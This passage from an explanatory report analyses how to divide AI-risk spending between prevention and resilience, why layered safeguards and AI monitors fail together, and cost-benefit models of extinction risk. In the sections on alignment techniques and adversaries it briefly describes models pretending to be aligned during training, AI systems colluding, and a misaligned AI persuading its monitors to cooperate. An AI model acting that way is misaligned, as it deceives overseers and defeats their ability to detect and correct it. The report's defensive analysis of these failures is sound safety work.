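The case for a mix depends on diminishing returns, with each further dollar cutting the probability or the damage by a smaller percentage than the last. Suppose instead that every billion spent on prevention takes 4 percentage points off the 20% probability, and every billion spent on resilience takes $20 billion off the $100 billion of damage. With $4 billion, the government can cut the probability to 4% or the damage to $20 billion, and either way the expected loss is $4 billion. If it splits the money equally, it faces a 12% chance of losing $60 billion, an expected loss of $7.2 billion.

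In this example, each billion achieves the same absolute reduction, but the percentage reduction grows. The first billion spent on prevention lowers the probability from 20% to 16%, a cut of one fifth, while the fourth lowers it from 8% to 4%, a cut of one half. Concentrating the budget on one side therefore works better here than splitting it. The equal split satisfies the allocation rule, because another dollar would buy the same percentage cut on either side, but it is the worst way to spend the whole budget. A planner who finds a split that satisfies the rule still has to compare it with spending everything on prevention or everything on resilience.

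Something similar applies to measures that work only when complete. Locking half the doors of a data centre may keep nobody out, and a backup that nobody can restore is useless. If a budget is too small to complete two such projects, it should be spent on one of them.

Chong found a subtler version of the problem in a model where the planner chooses both how much to spend and how to split it. In one example, three different combinations of prevention and resilience satisfy the balance condition. Two tie for best, one with more prevention and the other with more resilience. The third lies between them and is slightly worse.

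Chong also shows that the way a planner measures risk can rule out a mix of prevention and resilience. Banks often use Value-at-Risk, the loss they expect not to exceed with a given level of confidence, such as 90%. At that level, the measure leaves out any disaster with a probability of 10% or lower, however bad it would be. A planner who uses this measure will either do nothing, lower the probability just far enough to reach the threshold, or spend only on reducing the damage.

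In Chong's example, the disaster initially has a 30% chance of happening. At 90% confidence, the best plan cuts the probability to exactly 10% and leaves the damage unchanged. At 95% confidence, cutting the probability to the required 5% costs too much, so the best plan leaves it at 30% and cuts the damage by 7%. If the planner instead uses the average loss in the worst cases, known as Tail Value-at-Risk, the best plan can combine both kinds of measure. In AI policy, making an incident less harmful would likewise not count toward a target such as "less than a 10% chance of a serious incident".

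### How one measure changes the value of another

Prevention and resilience compete in one sense. A dollar spent preparing for a disaster saves less on average if the disaster is less likely, and preventing the disaster is worth less if it would do less damage. In the worked example, the first billion of resilience saves $10.1 billion of expected loss if the government has spent nothing on prevention, but only $1.8 billion if it has already spent $2.4 billion. This doesn't justify choosing only one, because the same billion cuts the expected loss by about half in either case, and the split depends on the percentage reduction.

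Spending on prevention can also change the cost of resilience, and vice versa. Chong gives the example of an IT department whose staff have to work on both prevention and recovery. Because they share staff, more of one makes the other more expensive. But an upgrade that gives the department a full list of its machines and software makes both cheaper. In the second case, the two are worth funding together even if neither would be worth its cost alone.

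Some measures work only in combination. An alarm could achieve almost nothing without people to respond to it, so a planner should treat the two as a single purchase. Other measures, such as the hospital's offline backups, lower both the probability and the damage. The planner adds the two percentage cuts before comparing such a measure with the alternatives.

Resilience may also make AI developers less careful. This would be an example of moral hazard, which means taking more risk because one is protected, as when a driver with full insurance parks on a dangerous street. The allocation rule can include this effect. The planner takes the percentage by which another dollar of resilience lowers the damage and subtracts the percentage by which it raises the probability of a disaster.

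Moral hazard is a reason to spend less on resilience, but it would have to be very strong to justify spending nothing. Suppose that each billion dollars spent on resilience led developers to behave in a way that multiplied the probability of disaster by 1.2. In the original worked example, the best split would move from $2.4 billion for prevention and $1.6 billion for resilience to about $2.8 billion and $1.2 billion, and the expected loss would rise from $1.31 billion to $1.70 billion. The best split would give resilience nothing only if each billion nearly doubled the probability.

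Insurance and prevention can also support each other. According to *Self-Protection and Self-Insurance for General Risk Models via a BSDE Approach* (Ceci and Cretarola, 2025), one of Ehrlich and Becker's main conclusions was that people may put less effort into preventing a loss when insurance becomes more expensive. Insurance can encourage prevention if the insurer sees what precautions a customer takes and charges less for good ones. If the insurer cannot see the precautions, the customer gains less from being careful.

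It can be hard to predict even whether resilience will make AI developers more or less careful. *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* (1988) shows that, even in a very simple model of an insurance market, people's efforts to avoid accidents need not change smoothly, or always in the same direction, as their insurance policy changes. A modest programme of AI resilience might have no effect on developers, while a larger one might cause a sudden drop in care. Evidence from the modest programme would then be a poor guide to the effects of the larger one.

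### Lessons from pandemics

Berry and Finnoff (2016) applied these ideas to pandemic policy in *Choosing between adaptation and prevention with an increasing probability of a pandemic*. They modelled a US policymaker who can spend money abroad, on detecting and containing outbreaks where new diseases tend to emerge, or at home, on hospitals and other preparations. They call the spending abroad prevention, because it makes a pandemic less likely, and the spending at home adaptation, because it reduces the damage.

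Unlike the worked example, the model covers many years, assumes the risk of a pandemic rises to 10% a year, and has the policymaker choose how much to spend. Equipment, skills and treatments lose 5% of their value each year and need replacing. A severe pandemic would cost $3 trillion if the country had made no preparations at home. The expected costs in the table include both spending and damage, with future costs converted to today's value.

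| Strategy | Expected cost | Eventual stock of prevention and adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $2.5 trillion | None |
| Prevention only | $177 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Adaptation only | $83 billion | $16.0 billion |
| Best mix | $49 billion | $2.2 billion prevention, $4.3 billion adaptation |

The best mix costs about 40% less than adaptation alone and needs a stock less than half as large. This again reflects diminishing returns, since the first few billion dollars on each side provide most of the benefit. The model also has a second balanced solution, with $8.1 billion of adaptation and only $0.5 billion of prevention. It costs $52 billion, close to the cost of the best mix despite the very different split.

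These results are weak evidence about how much any country should spend, because Berry and Finnoff did not measure how well prevention and adaptation work. They chose values that would make the best amounts of spending resemble those of past health campaigns, such as the eradication of smallpox. The model is more useful for showing what changes the best mix of prevention and adaptation.

Time is one such factor. In this model, prevention mostly delays pandemics, because avoiding one this year does not remove the risk of one next year. With the best mix in place, a pandemic would do about $94 billion of damage. Avoiding it now would still leave about $46 billion of expected future costs, so the benefit is only about half the damage avoided. This is the main reason the best mix contains about twice as much adaptation as prevention. Simply multiplying probability by damage does not account for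 this. Withholding an AI model also mostly delays the risk when competitors will soon release a similar one, although the delay is worth more if people use it to prepare.

The best mix also depends on how quickly measures lose their value. When Berry and Finnoff raised the annual loss from 5% to 7.5% for both prevention and adaptation, the best mix shifted towards adaptation. They add that if the loss were high enough, the policymaker should invest only in adaptation. AI safeguards may wear out much faster than hospitals, because new models and jailbreaks appear every few months. But defences such as software patches also go out of date, and the result would be different if prevention and adaptation lost value at different rates.

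A rising risk can also change the split. Berry, Finnoff and Horan (2022) wrote in Fortune that prevention becomes relatively more important as the background risk of pandemics grows. In the 2016 model, this happens because Berry and Finnoff assume that prevention works better when the risk is higher, for instance because dangerous places become easier to identify. They acknowledge that prevention could instead work less well, since more travel and trade could make outbreaks harder to contain. The effect on the mix would then be unclear. The effect is equally uncertain for AI. More capable models might make dangerous projects easier to spot because the models need large data centres, or harder to stop because more people can run them.

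### What nobody can yet estimate for AI

The most important missing number is the percentage of risk that the next dollar would remove. Laboratory tests of AI models can measure the share of attacks a safeguard blocks, but not how much an extra $100 million for safeguards would lower the chance of a real disaster, since attackers may switch to another model or method. The same is true of resilience. A hospital can measure how long it takes to restore its records, but not how much it would lose to an AI system more capable than any that has attacked it so far.

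Nobody knows what share of the damage would be permanent either, and that share determines whether a mix or prevention alone is best in the worked example. Other unknowns include how developers would respond to better preparation, how quickly each measure would go out of date, and whether returns diminish smoothly or depend on crossing a threshold. Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and say the central problem they leave unsolved is how to estimate the probability, severity and spread of harm from real data on AI agents.

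A planner can still allow for some of this uncertainty. Suppose the government thinks the two versions of the worked example are equally likely: the first, where most of the damage is avoidable, and the second, where most of it is permanent. It would then minimize expected loss by spending about $3.2 billion on prevention and $0.8 billion on resilience.

| Prevention / resilience ($bn) | Loss if most damage is avoidable ($bn) | Loss if most damage is permanent ($bn) | Average ($bn) |
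|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 / 1.6 | 1.31 | 3.34 | 2.32 |
| 3.2 / 0.8 | 1.53 | 2.58 | 2.06 |
| 4.0 / 0 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The compromise is worse than the best choice in both cases, but by at most about 16%. Planning for the wrong case raises the expected loss by 43% if the damage turns out to be permanent, and by 77% if it turns out to be avoidable. The compromise relies on invented formulas for what the money achieves, so it supports giving some money to both prevention and resilience more strongly than it supports any particular split.

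## What if the safeguards fail together?

The three-layer formula for extinction is right only if the figure used for each layer is the chance that it fails once the earlier layers have failed. Multiplying the layers' usual failure rates instead assumes that the layers are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely.

Much of the appeal of defence in depth depends on the assumption that safeguards fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together 10% of the time, and using all ten is no safer than using one.

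### A small common cause

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose an AI company has three safeguards against dangerous requests: the model's training to refuse, a filter on its answers, and a monitor that looks for abusive accounts. Each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail at once 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose that 2% of the time a single cause, such as a new kind of jailbreak, defeats all three. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, so it must fail about 8.16% of the time when the common cause is absent. The chance that all three fail is then:

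0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0816³ ≈ 2.05%

This is about 20 times the figure for independent failures, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each one's failure rate is the same as before. The difference appears only in how often a safeguard fails once the earlier ones have failed. The second fails 27% of the time when the first has failed, and the third fails 77% of the time when the first two have.

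A common cause also changes which improvements are worth buying.

| Change | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05% |
| Halve each layer's separate failures | 2.01% |
| Add a fourth layer like the other three | 2.00% |
| Halve the common cause | 1.05% |
| Add a layer that fails 50% of the time, for unrelated reasons | 1.03% |
| Add a layer that fails 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons | 0.21% |

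A mediocre safeguard with unrelated weaknesses is worth far more here than a good one that shares the weaknesses of the rest.

Safeguards can also fail together without one fault disabling them all, because some attacks are hard for every safeguard to stop. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 2% of the easier half of attacks and 18% of the harder half, and their failures are independent within each half. Each safeguard misses 10% of attacks overall, but 0.29% of attacks get past all three, nearly three times the 0.1% expected if failures were independent across all attacks.

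Software engineers have studied this problem since 1986, when Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same test cases much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

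Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average group would have failed less than once.

### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for giving AI systems the goals that their developers intend:

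- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer.
- AI feedback: another AI model does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
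- Iterated amplification: a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats the process.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and adjust it.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own to pursue.

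They then ask which of these could fail under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety, such as weaker performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
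| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Alignment training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations | All except Scientist AI | – |

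Some entries are marked "unclear" because Dung and Mai's text conflicts with their table. For example, they list iterated amplification in the table as not prone to pretence or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five weaknesses. They are also the easiest to use, because they fit the way developers already train models. A company that combines only these three may therefore have much less protection than the number of techniques suggests. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since the only condition that could clearly defeat both is dangerous behaviour in new situations. However, Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general-purpose system.

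The comparison rests on reasoning about how each technique works, not on measurements of how often the techniques fail together. Two techniques with the same weakness may not fail at the same time. For instance, a sudden jump in capabilities might defeat human feedback but leave debate working. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, safety testing and government controls, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from the techniques compared.

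They conclude that research funding should often favour techniques with unrelated weaknesses, even over more reliable ones. The example of the fourth layer supports this. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the weaknesses that the three cheapest techniques share, but they cost more, and companies that fear falling behind competitors are unlikely to pay for them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might.

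### Four ways humanity could survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the same reasoning to humanity's survival over the next few thousand years. By destruction they mean extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices. They describe four routes by which humanity could avoid it:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
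- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity needs only one of these to work. To estimate the chance of destruction, Cappelen and colleagues take the chance that there is no technical plateau, multiply it by the chance that a ban fails if there is no technical plateau, and continue in the same way through alignment and oversight. They show how the result varies with a reader's outlook:

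| Outlook | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist gives each of the four routes nine times the chance of failure that the strong optimist does, so the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers because each route faces serious obstacles, and they put the risk at 5% or more. The probabilities they use are illustrative, so that conclusion depends on how well they have judged the obstacles.

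The method still works when safeguards tend to fail together, because each safeguard's chance of success is conditional on the earlier ones having failed. But the calculation must use those conditional chances rather than each safeguard's general chance of success. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that alignment and oversight face some of the same problems. Both depend on fallible people and tools, and conflict between AI systems and humans would make both harder. Suppose the moderate optimist gives oversight a 50% chance of success in general, but only a 20% chance against systems that alignment has failed to make safe. Using the 20% figure raises the risk of destruction from 6.25% to 10%.

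The failure of one safeguard can also make another more likely to work. In a scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets around the technology and destroys humanity. Losing the city might have led to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues want people to be ready to turn any accident or near miss into support for a ban, though they don't advocate causing accidents. They admit that this often fails. Cars, for example, kill over a million people a year and remain legal.

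Dung, who also compared alignment techniques, objected that humanity might survive by a route not on the list, such as aligned AI systems restraining misaligned ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they were happy to add this as a fifth route. They agreed that their result is in principle an upper bound, but doubted that it was much too high. The bound holds only if the conditional chances are right, and someone who overlooks the overlap between alignment and oversight could still get a figure that is too low.

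### Does resilience fail for different reasons?

None of the four original routes relies on resilience, except for disabling dangerous systems, which is a form of emergency response. Adding resilience would help most if it could still work after the original routes had failed.

In many smaller disasters, resilience could probably still work if prevention failed. A model may learn the wrong goal, or a jailbreak may get past a filter, but neither affects whether a hospital can restore its records from offline copies. Those copies are more likely to fail for unrelated reasons, such as nobody having tested them or the hospital having too few staff to restore the records.

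A shared mistake can still weaken both prevention and resilience. If companies and governments underestimate the next generation of models, company safeguards and government emergency plans may both be inadequate. A risk was similarly underestimated at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) recounts how an electrical fault there in 2008 released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The flow was far greater than the worst case in an earlier risk analysis. All safeguards designed for that worst case would have had the same weakness, however many there were.

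Failures of prevention can also wear resilience down. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a possible path to catastrophe in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economic and political institutions until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. On this path, resilience might look strong when a planner first measures it but be much weaker by the time society needs it. The path is a hypothesis, but it is a reason to measure resilience again after a run of small incidents.

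### Defences that use the same AI models

Resilience loses much of its independence if it runs on the same AI as the systems it protects against. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers software that AI models write, defend and test. Let b be the chance that the model writing the software introduces a flaw in a given situation, and t the chance that the model checking it misses the flaw. The average chance that a flaw escapes is:

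average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the second model, the checker, tends to miss mistakes in the same situations where the first model tends to make them. Ghanem proposes testing for this by comparing how often the checker misses flaws that someone else planted with how often it misses flaws that the first model wrote. If it misses 10% of the planted flaws but 30% of the first model's, flaws escape three times as often as they would if the two models failed independently.

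Buying the two models from different companies may not solve the problem, because both may have learned from the same public code. Ghanem recommends adding tools that work differently, such as fixed-rule analysers and mathematical proofs, though these help only with the kinds of flaw they cover. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested two AI checkers that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions by AI agents. Together they let 5.2% through, almost five times the rate expected if their misses were independent. When an AI checker was paired with a fixed-rule one, their misses were close to independent. Nobody has yet measured whether the models used for writing, defending and testing all fail together.

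The same problem can affect many organisations at once. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites earlier work showing that when institutions all use one model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them. If every hospital in a region uses the same model to spot intruders, an attack that gets past it in one hospital may get past it in all of them. The region could then lose a form of resilience, because hospitals can take each other's patients only if some of them stay open.

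However, safeguards can fail together for reasons other than a shared model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can agree more than expected because some questions are easy for all of them and others are hard for all of them. Switching some hospitals to another model helps if the first model has a blind spot that the other lacks, but does little if the attack is hard for any model to detect. In that case, the money would be better spent on recovery.

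### Adversaries that look for the common cause

The earlier examples treat failures as random, but an attacker can choose where to attack. If half of all attacks are hard to stop and an attacker uses only those, the chance of getting past all three safeguards rises from 0.29% to 0.58%. A shared cause of failure is much more dangerous, because a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard may turn up in only 2% of ordinary attempts, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time until someone fixes it. Failure rates from accidents or random tests are therefore a poor guide to the risk from a determined adversary.

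An attacker may be able to create a common cause of failure. Ghanem cites research showing that people can, at modest cost, plant harmful examples in the public data used to train AI models. If the models that write software and the models that check it learn from the same data, one such attack could affect both. A misaligned AI system could also look for shared weaknesses, and might persuade the AI systems that monitor it to cooperate with it.

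Defences that an attacker cannot study or reach are the most useful when other safeguards fail together. A hospital's offline backups are a good example, provided the attacker has not corrupted the records before staff copy them.

### Normal accidents in tightly coupled systems

Safeguards can fail together even without an adversary or an obvious common cause. Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which Jackson applies to AI, attributes such accidents to the combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. In Perrow's example, two faults together start a fire and silence the fire alarm. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast, people cannot easily stop them or isolate failed parts, and there is no other way to keep the work going.

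A university is complex, but it has spare time and other ways of getting things done, so a mistake there rarely spreads far. In a tightly coupled system, damage can spread before anyone understands it. Adding another safeguard may not help, because it can interact with the other parts in unexpected ways. Perrow's warning is useful because the arithmetic of defence in depth depends on a new layer leaving the existing ones as reliable as before.

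Jackson expects AI agents to make both properties worse. Companies are adding agents to systems that are already complex, and the agents act faster than people can respond. An agent can also start an accident without any part breaking, by following apparently clear instructions in a way nobody expected. The theory doesn't predict how often AI accidents will happen or how much damage they will do, so it supports some spending on resilience but doesn't show how much.

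Infrastructure is a likely route for such accidents to spread, because power grids, communications and data centres connect organisations that otherwise have little to do with each other. Jackson cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed millions of computers in July 2024. The software was itself a safeguard, and because it was so widely used, one company's error disrupted many organisations at once. An AI accident that disabled communications could likewise cause damage and hinder the emergency services at the same time.

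Many of Jackson's recommendations would loosen the coupling. A company can limit how many orders an agent places in an hour, so that a mistake doesn't result in thousands of unwanted parts. Data-centre operators can develop ways to shut down one customer's AI system without cutting off other customers' systems, including any that other organisations need for their own response. Infrastructure operators can keep manual controls and alternative communications that work without AI. These fallbacks are less efficient than automation and cost money to maintain alongside it, so an operator under pressure to cut costs may be tempted to remove them.

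## What do cost-benefit and cost-effectiveness studies find?

The allocation rule starts from a fixed budget, which cost-benefit studies can help to set because they compare the money value of the harm avoided with the cost of avoiding it. Cost-effectiveness studies compare what a dollar achieves in different uses, so they are more directly relevant to splitting the budget between prevention and resilience. The main economic studies of AI risk are cost-benefit studies, and most of them are about human extinction. The few direct comparisons are between AI safety and preparation for disasters that may have nothing to do with AI.

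### What is it worth to avoid extinction?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of a statistical life, which US government agencies put at about $10 million when they set safety policy. This figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, not the price at which anyone would agree to die. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

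By this measure, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 20 years, people could spread that sum over the period by paying about 5% of GDP a year. These amounts are upper limits because they assume the money removes the whole risk.

Jones also compares AI risk with Covid-19. The disease killed 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate that Jones puts at about 0.3%, and people's efforts to avoid it cost the United States nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least 0.3%, so similar spending might be worthwhile. In earlier work with two colleagues, Jones calculated that Americans should be willing to pay about 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%.

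The comparison shows that people will accept large losses when they face a risk of this size, but not that they got good value. The 1.3 million deaths happened despite the lost output, and Jones acknowledges that 4% was not clearly the right amount. People also knew that staying at home would reduce Covid infections, whereas there is no equally obvious way to use 4% of GDP to reduce the risk from AI.

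### Jones's model

Jones therefore needs a model that includes how effectively spending reduces the risk. In the baseline version, a typical person lives through a ten-year period, at the end of which AI may kill everyone. Each dollar spent on reducing the risk is a dollar less for consumption. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar would be worth the same whether it went to reducing the risk or to consumption.

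The baseline risk is 1%. Jones assumes that no amount of money can remove half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. After a country has spent n years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is:

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5ⁿ

In Jones's model, spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The model leaves out the welfare of future generations unless stated otherwise. Jones changes one assumption at a time and reports what share of GDP the country should spend each year.

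| Case | Best annual spending (% of GDP) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

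The best level of spending is large in these figures, but it can drop to zero quite suddenly. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the avoidable risk, the best level is 7.2% of GDP. If it would remove only about 15%, the best level in the model is zero, because even the first dollar is not worth spending. Jones gives other examples where it is zero, such as when the initial risk is only 0.1%.

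To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the avoidable share from 0% to 100%, and the share of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove from 0% to 99%. The value of a life and the length of the period also varied. Another set of runs added a future generation, and a third raised the maximum risk to 10%.

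| | Main version | With one future generation | Risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best spending (% of GDP) | 8.1 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Runs where the best spending is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs where it is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

Jones concludes from this that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. The 65% is the share of runs in which such spending is justified when every value in Jones's chosen ranges is treated as equally likely, not the probability that it is justified in reality. The ranges for effectiveness aren't based on data.

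### Do the costs and benefits match?

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the $100,000 that a person should be willing to pay to eliminate a 1% risk of death, if a life is valued at $10 million. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and remove only a third of the risk, a reduction worth about $33,000.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones values a life at about 180 years of consumption, but a period in the model lasts ten years, and the equation for the best level of spending treats the cost of a whole period as if it were the cost of one year. In the model's units, a life is worth 18 periods of consumption. With that correction, and with Jones's own allowances for ageing and for discounting the future, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys a reduction in risk worth only about 42 cents, so the best level of spending is zero.

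The corrected model still supports heavy spending if the risk is larger. With a ten-year period, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% of GDP that Jones gives for a 1% risk therefore applies to a 10% risk, and the 8.3% for a 0.5% risk applies to a 5% risk. Spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Either would be high enough, but the survey did not ask specifically about the next decade.

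How much is worth spending also depends on the weight given to future people. If one future generation counts as much as Jones assumes, the corrected model supports spending about 2.7% of GDP even against a 1% risk. If future people are given no weight, a rough calculation suggests that spending anything would be worthwhile in fewer than a quarter of the main simulation's runs, compared with two thirds in the published results.

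So the argument depends more on the size of the risk than Jones suggests. In an article from Stanford's business school, Stanford GSB (2026), Jones says that even a 1% probability would warrant actions that are "economically large and meaningful", but this does not hold under the baseline assumptions about effectiveness if only people alive today are counted. A 1% risk could still justify substantial spending if it is more effective than Jones assumes, which is quite possible because the baseline figure is a guess.

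Jones's model is also of little help in deciding how to divide the money. In the model, "spending" means anything that makes extinction less likely, including both alignment research and shelters. Nearly all the measures Jones suggested in slides from August 2025 were preventive, such as slowing down, concentrating on narrow AI for uses like medical research, and taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. The model assigns no value to resilience against smaller disasters, because the only harm it counts is extinction.

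### How much risk would be worth taking for faster growth?

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for the wealth that AI might bring. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI kills humanity or permanently disempowers it. Growiec and Prettner break it into four probabilities:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

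Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions in society, and p₃ the chance that it is misaligned when it does. In the last term, p₄ is the chance that a system that starts out aligned later goes wrong and cannot be corrected. Someone who puts all four at 50% gets a p(doom) of about 19%.

They then imagine a planner who chooses on behalf of humanity. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year for ever. With one, it grows by perhaps 30% a year, unless the AI is misaligned, in which case everybody dies at once. The highest risk that the planner would accept depends mainly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. These are the results when the planner discounts the future by 3% a year:

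| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(The paper's text gives the third figure as 0.0028% in one place, but its table shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

The huge drop between 1 and 1.5 occurs because there is a limit to how good life can get only when risk aversion is above 1, and even enormous wealth brings people only a little closer to that limit. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support. They also worry that a few political leaders and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks will make the decision in practice.

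The planner is just as cautious about a delayed disaster. With risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover.

However, the 0.28% figure also depends on an assumption that gets much less attention, about the level of consumption at which life has no value. In the model, that level is 1. Working backwards from the published thresholds gives a present consumption of about 47,000, which appears to be in dollars a year. If so, the model treats life as worth living on anything over a dollar a year, and people today already have more than 99% of the greatest possible well-being. That would help explain why the planner refuses to take the risk, since there is so little left to gain.

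This assumption implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption. Jones's $10 million, spread over the roughly 40 years an average American has left, comes to about 4.5 years' consumption for each year of life. If Growiec and Prettner's planner valued life as Jones does, the highest acceptable risk would be about 20% instead of 0.28%. Such a large difference is a reason to distrust any precise threshold, including the 20%, since nobody has good evidence on how people value extinction or an economy that grows by 30% a year.

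The finding that the planner would pay a great deal for safety is more robust. By the same equations, permanently giving up 10% of consumption would be worthwhile if it removed an immediate extinction risk of only 0.004%. With Jones's value of life, the risk would have to be about 0.3%, which is still small compared with many experts' estimates. A planner might therefore accept a fairly large risk that could not be reduced, but still pay a great deal to reduce it if that were possible.

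Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. They calculate what eliminating the risk would be worth, but do not estimate what it would cost or whether money could do it, so their results don't fully support this conclusion. Their model also makes no allowance for resilience. It assumes that a misaligned AI kills everyone once it has taken over, so only spending before the takeover can help. This matches the earlier result that prevention should get all the funding when preparation can save almost nothing.

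### What would the money have to achieve?

Nobody knows how much risk a given budget would remove, but researchers can use break-even analysis to work out how much it would have to remove to pay for itself. In March 2026 RAND, a US research organisation, published a break-even analysis of a major national investment in trustworthy AI research. According to a summary on Society Speaks (2026), a public discussion site, the researchers examine whether the investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

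Using Jones's figures, the lives of about 340 million Americans, at $10 million each, are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A research programme that cost $10 billion would break even if it did nothing but lower the probability of their all dying by 1 in 340,000. If its only purpose were to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, it would have to lower the probability of that disaster by one percentage point to break even.

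Nobody could check whether a programme had met the extinction target, though it sounds much easier. No experiment can distinguish a research programme that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 340,000 from one that lowers it by 1 in 34 million, and the second would be a waste of money by this standard. With stakes this high, almost any programme can pass a break-even test if its supporters can guess at its effects. The test is more useful for ruling out programmes, such as one that would need to lower the risk by 20 percentage points to pay for itself.

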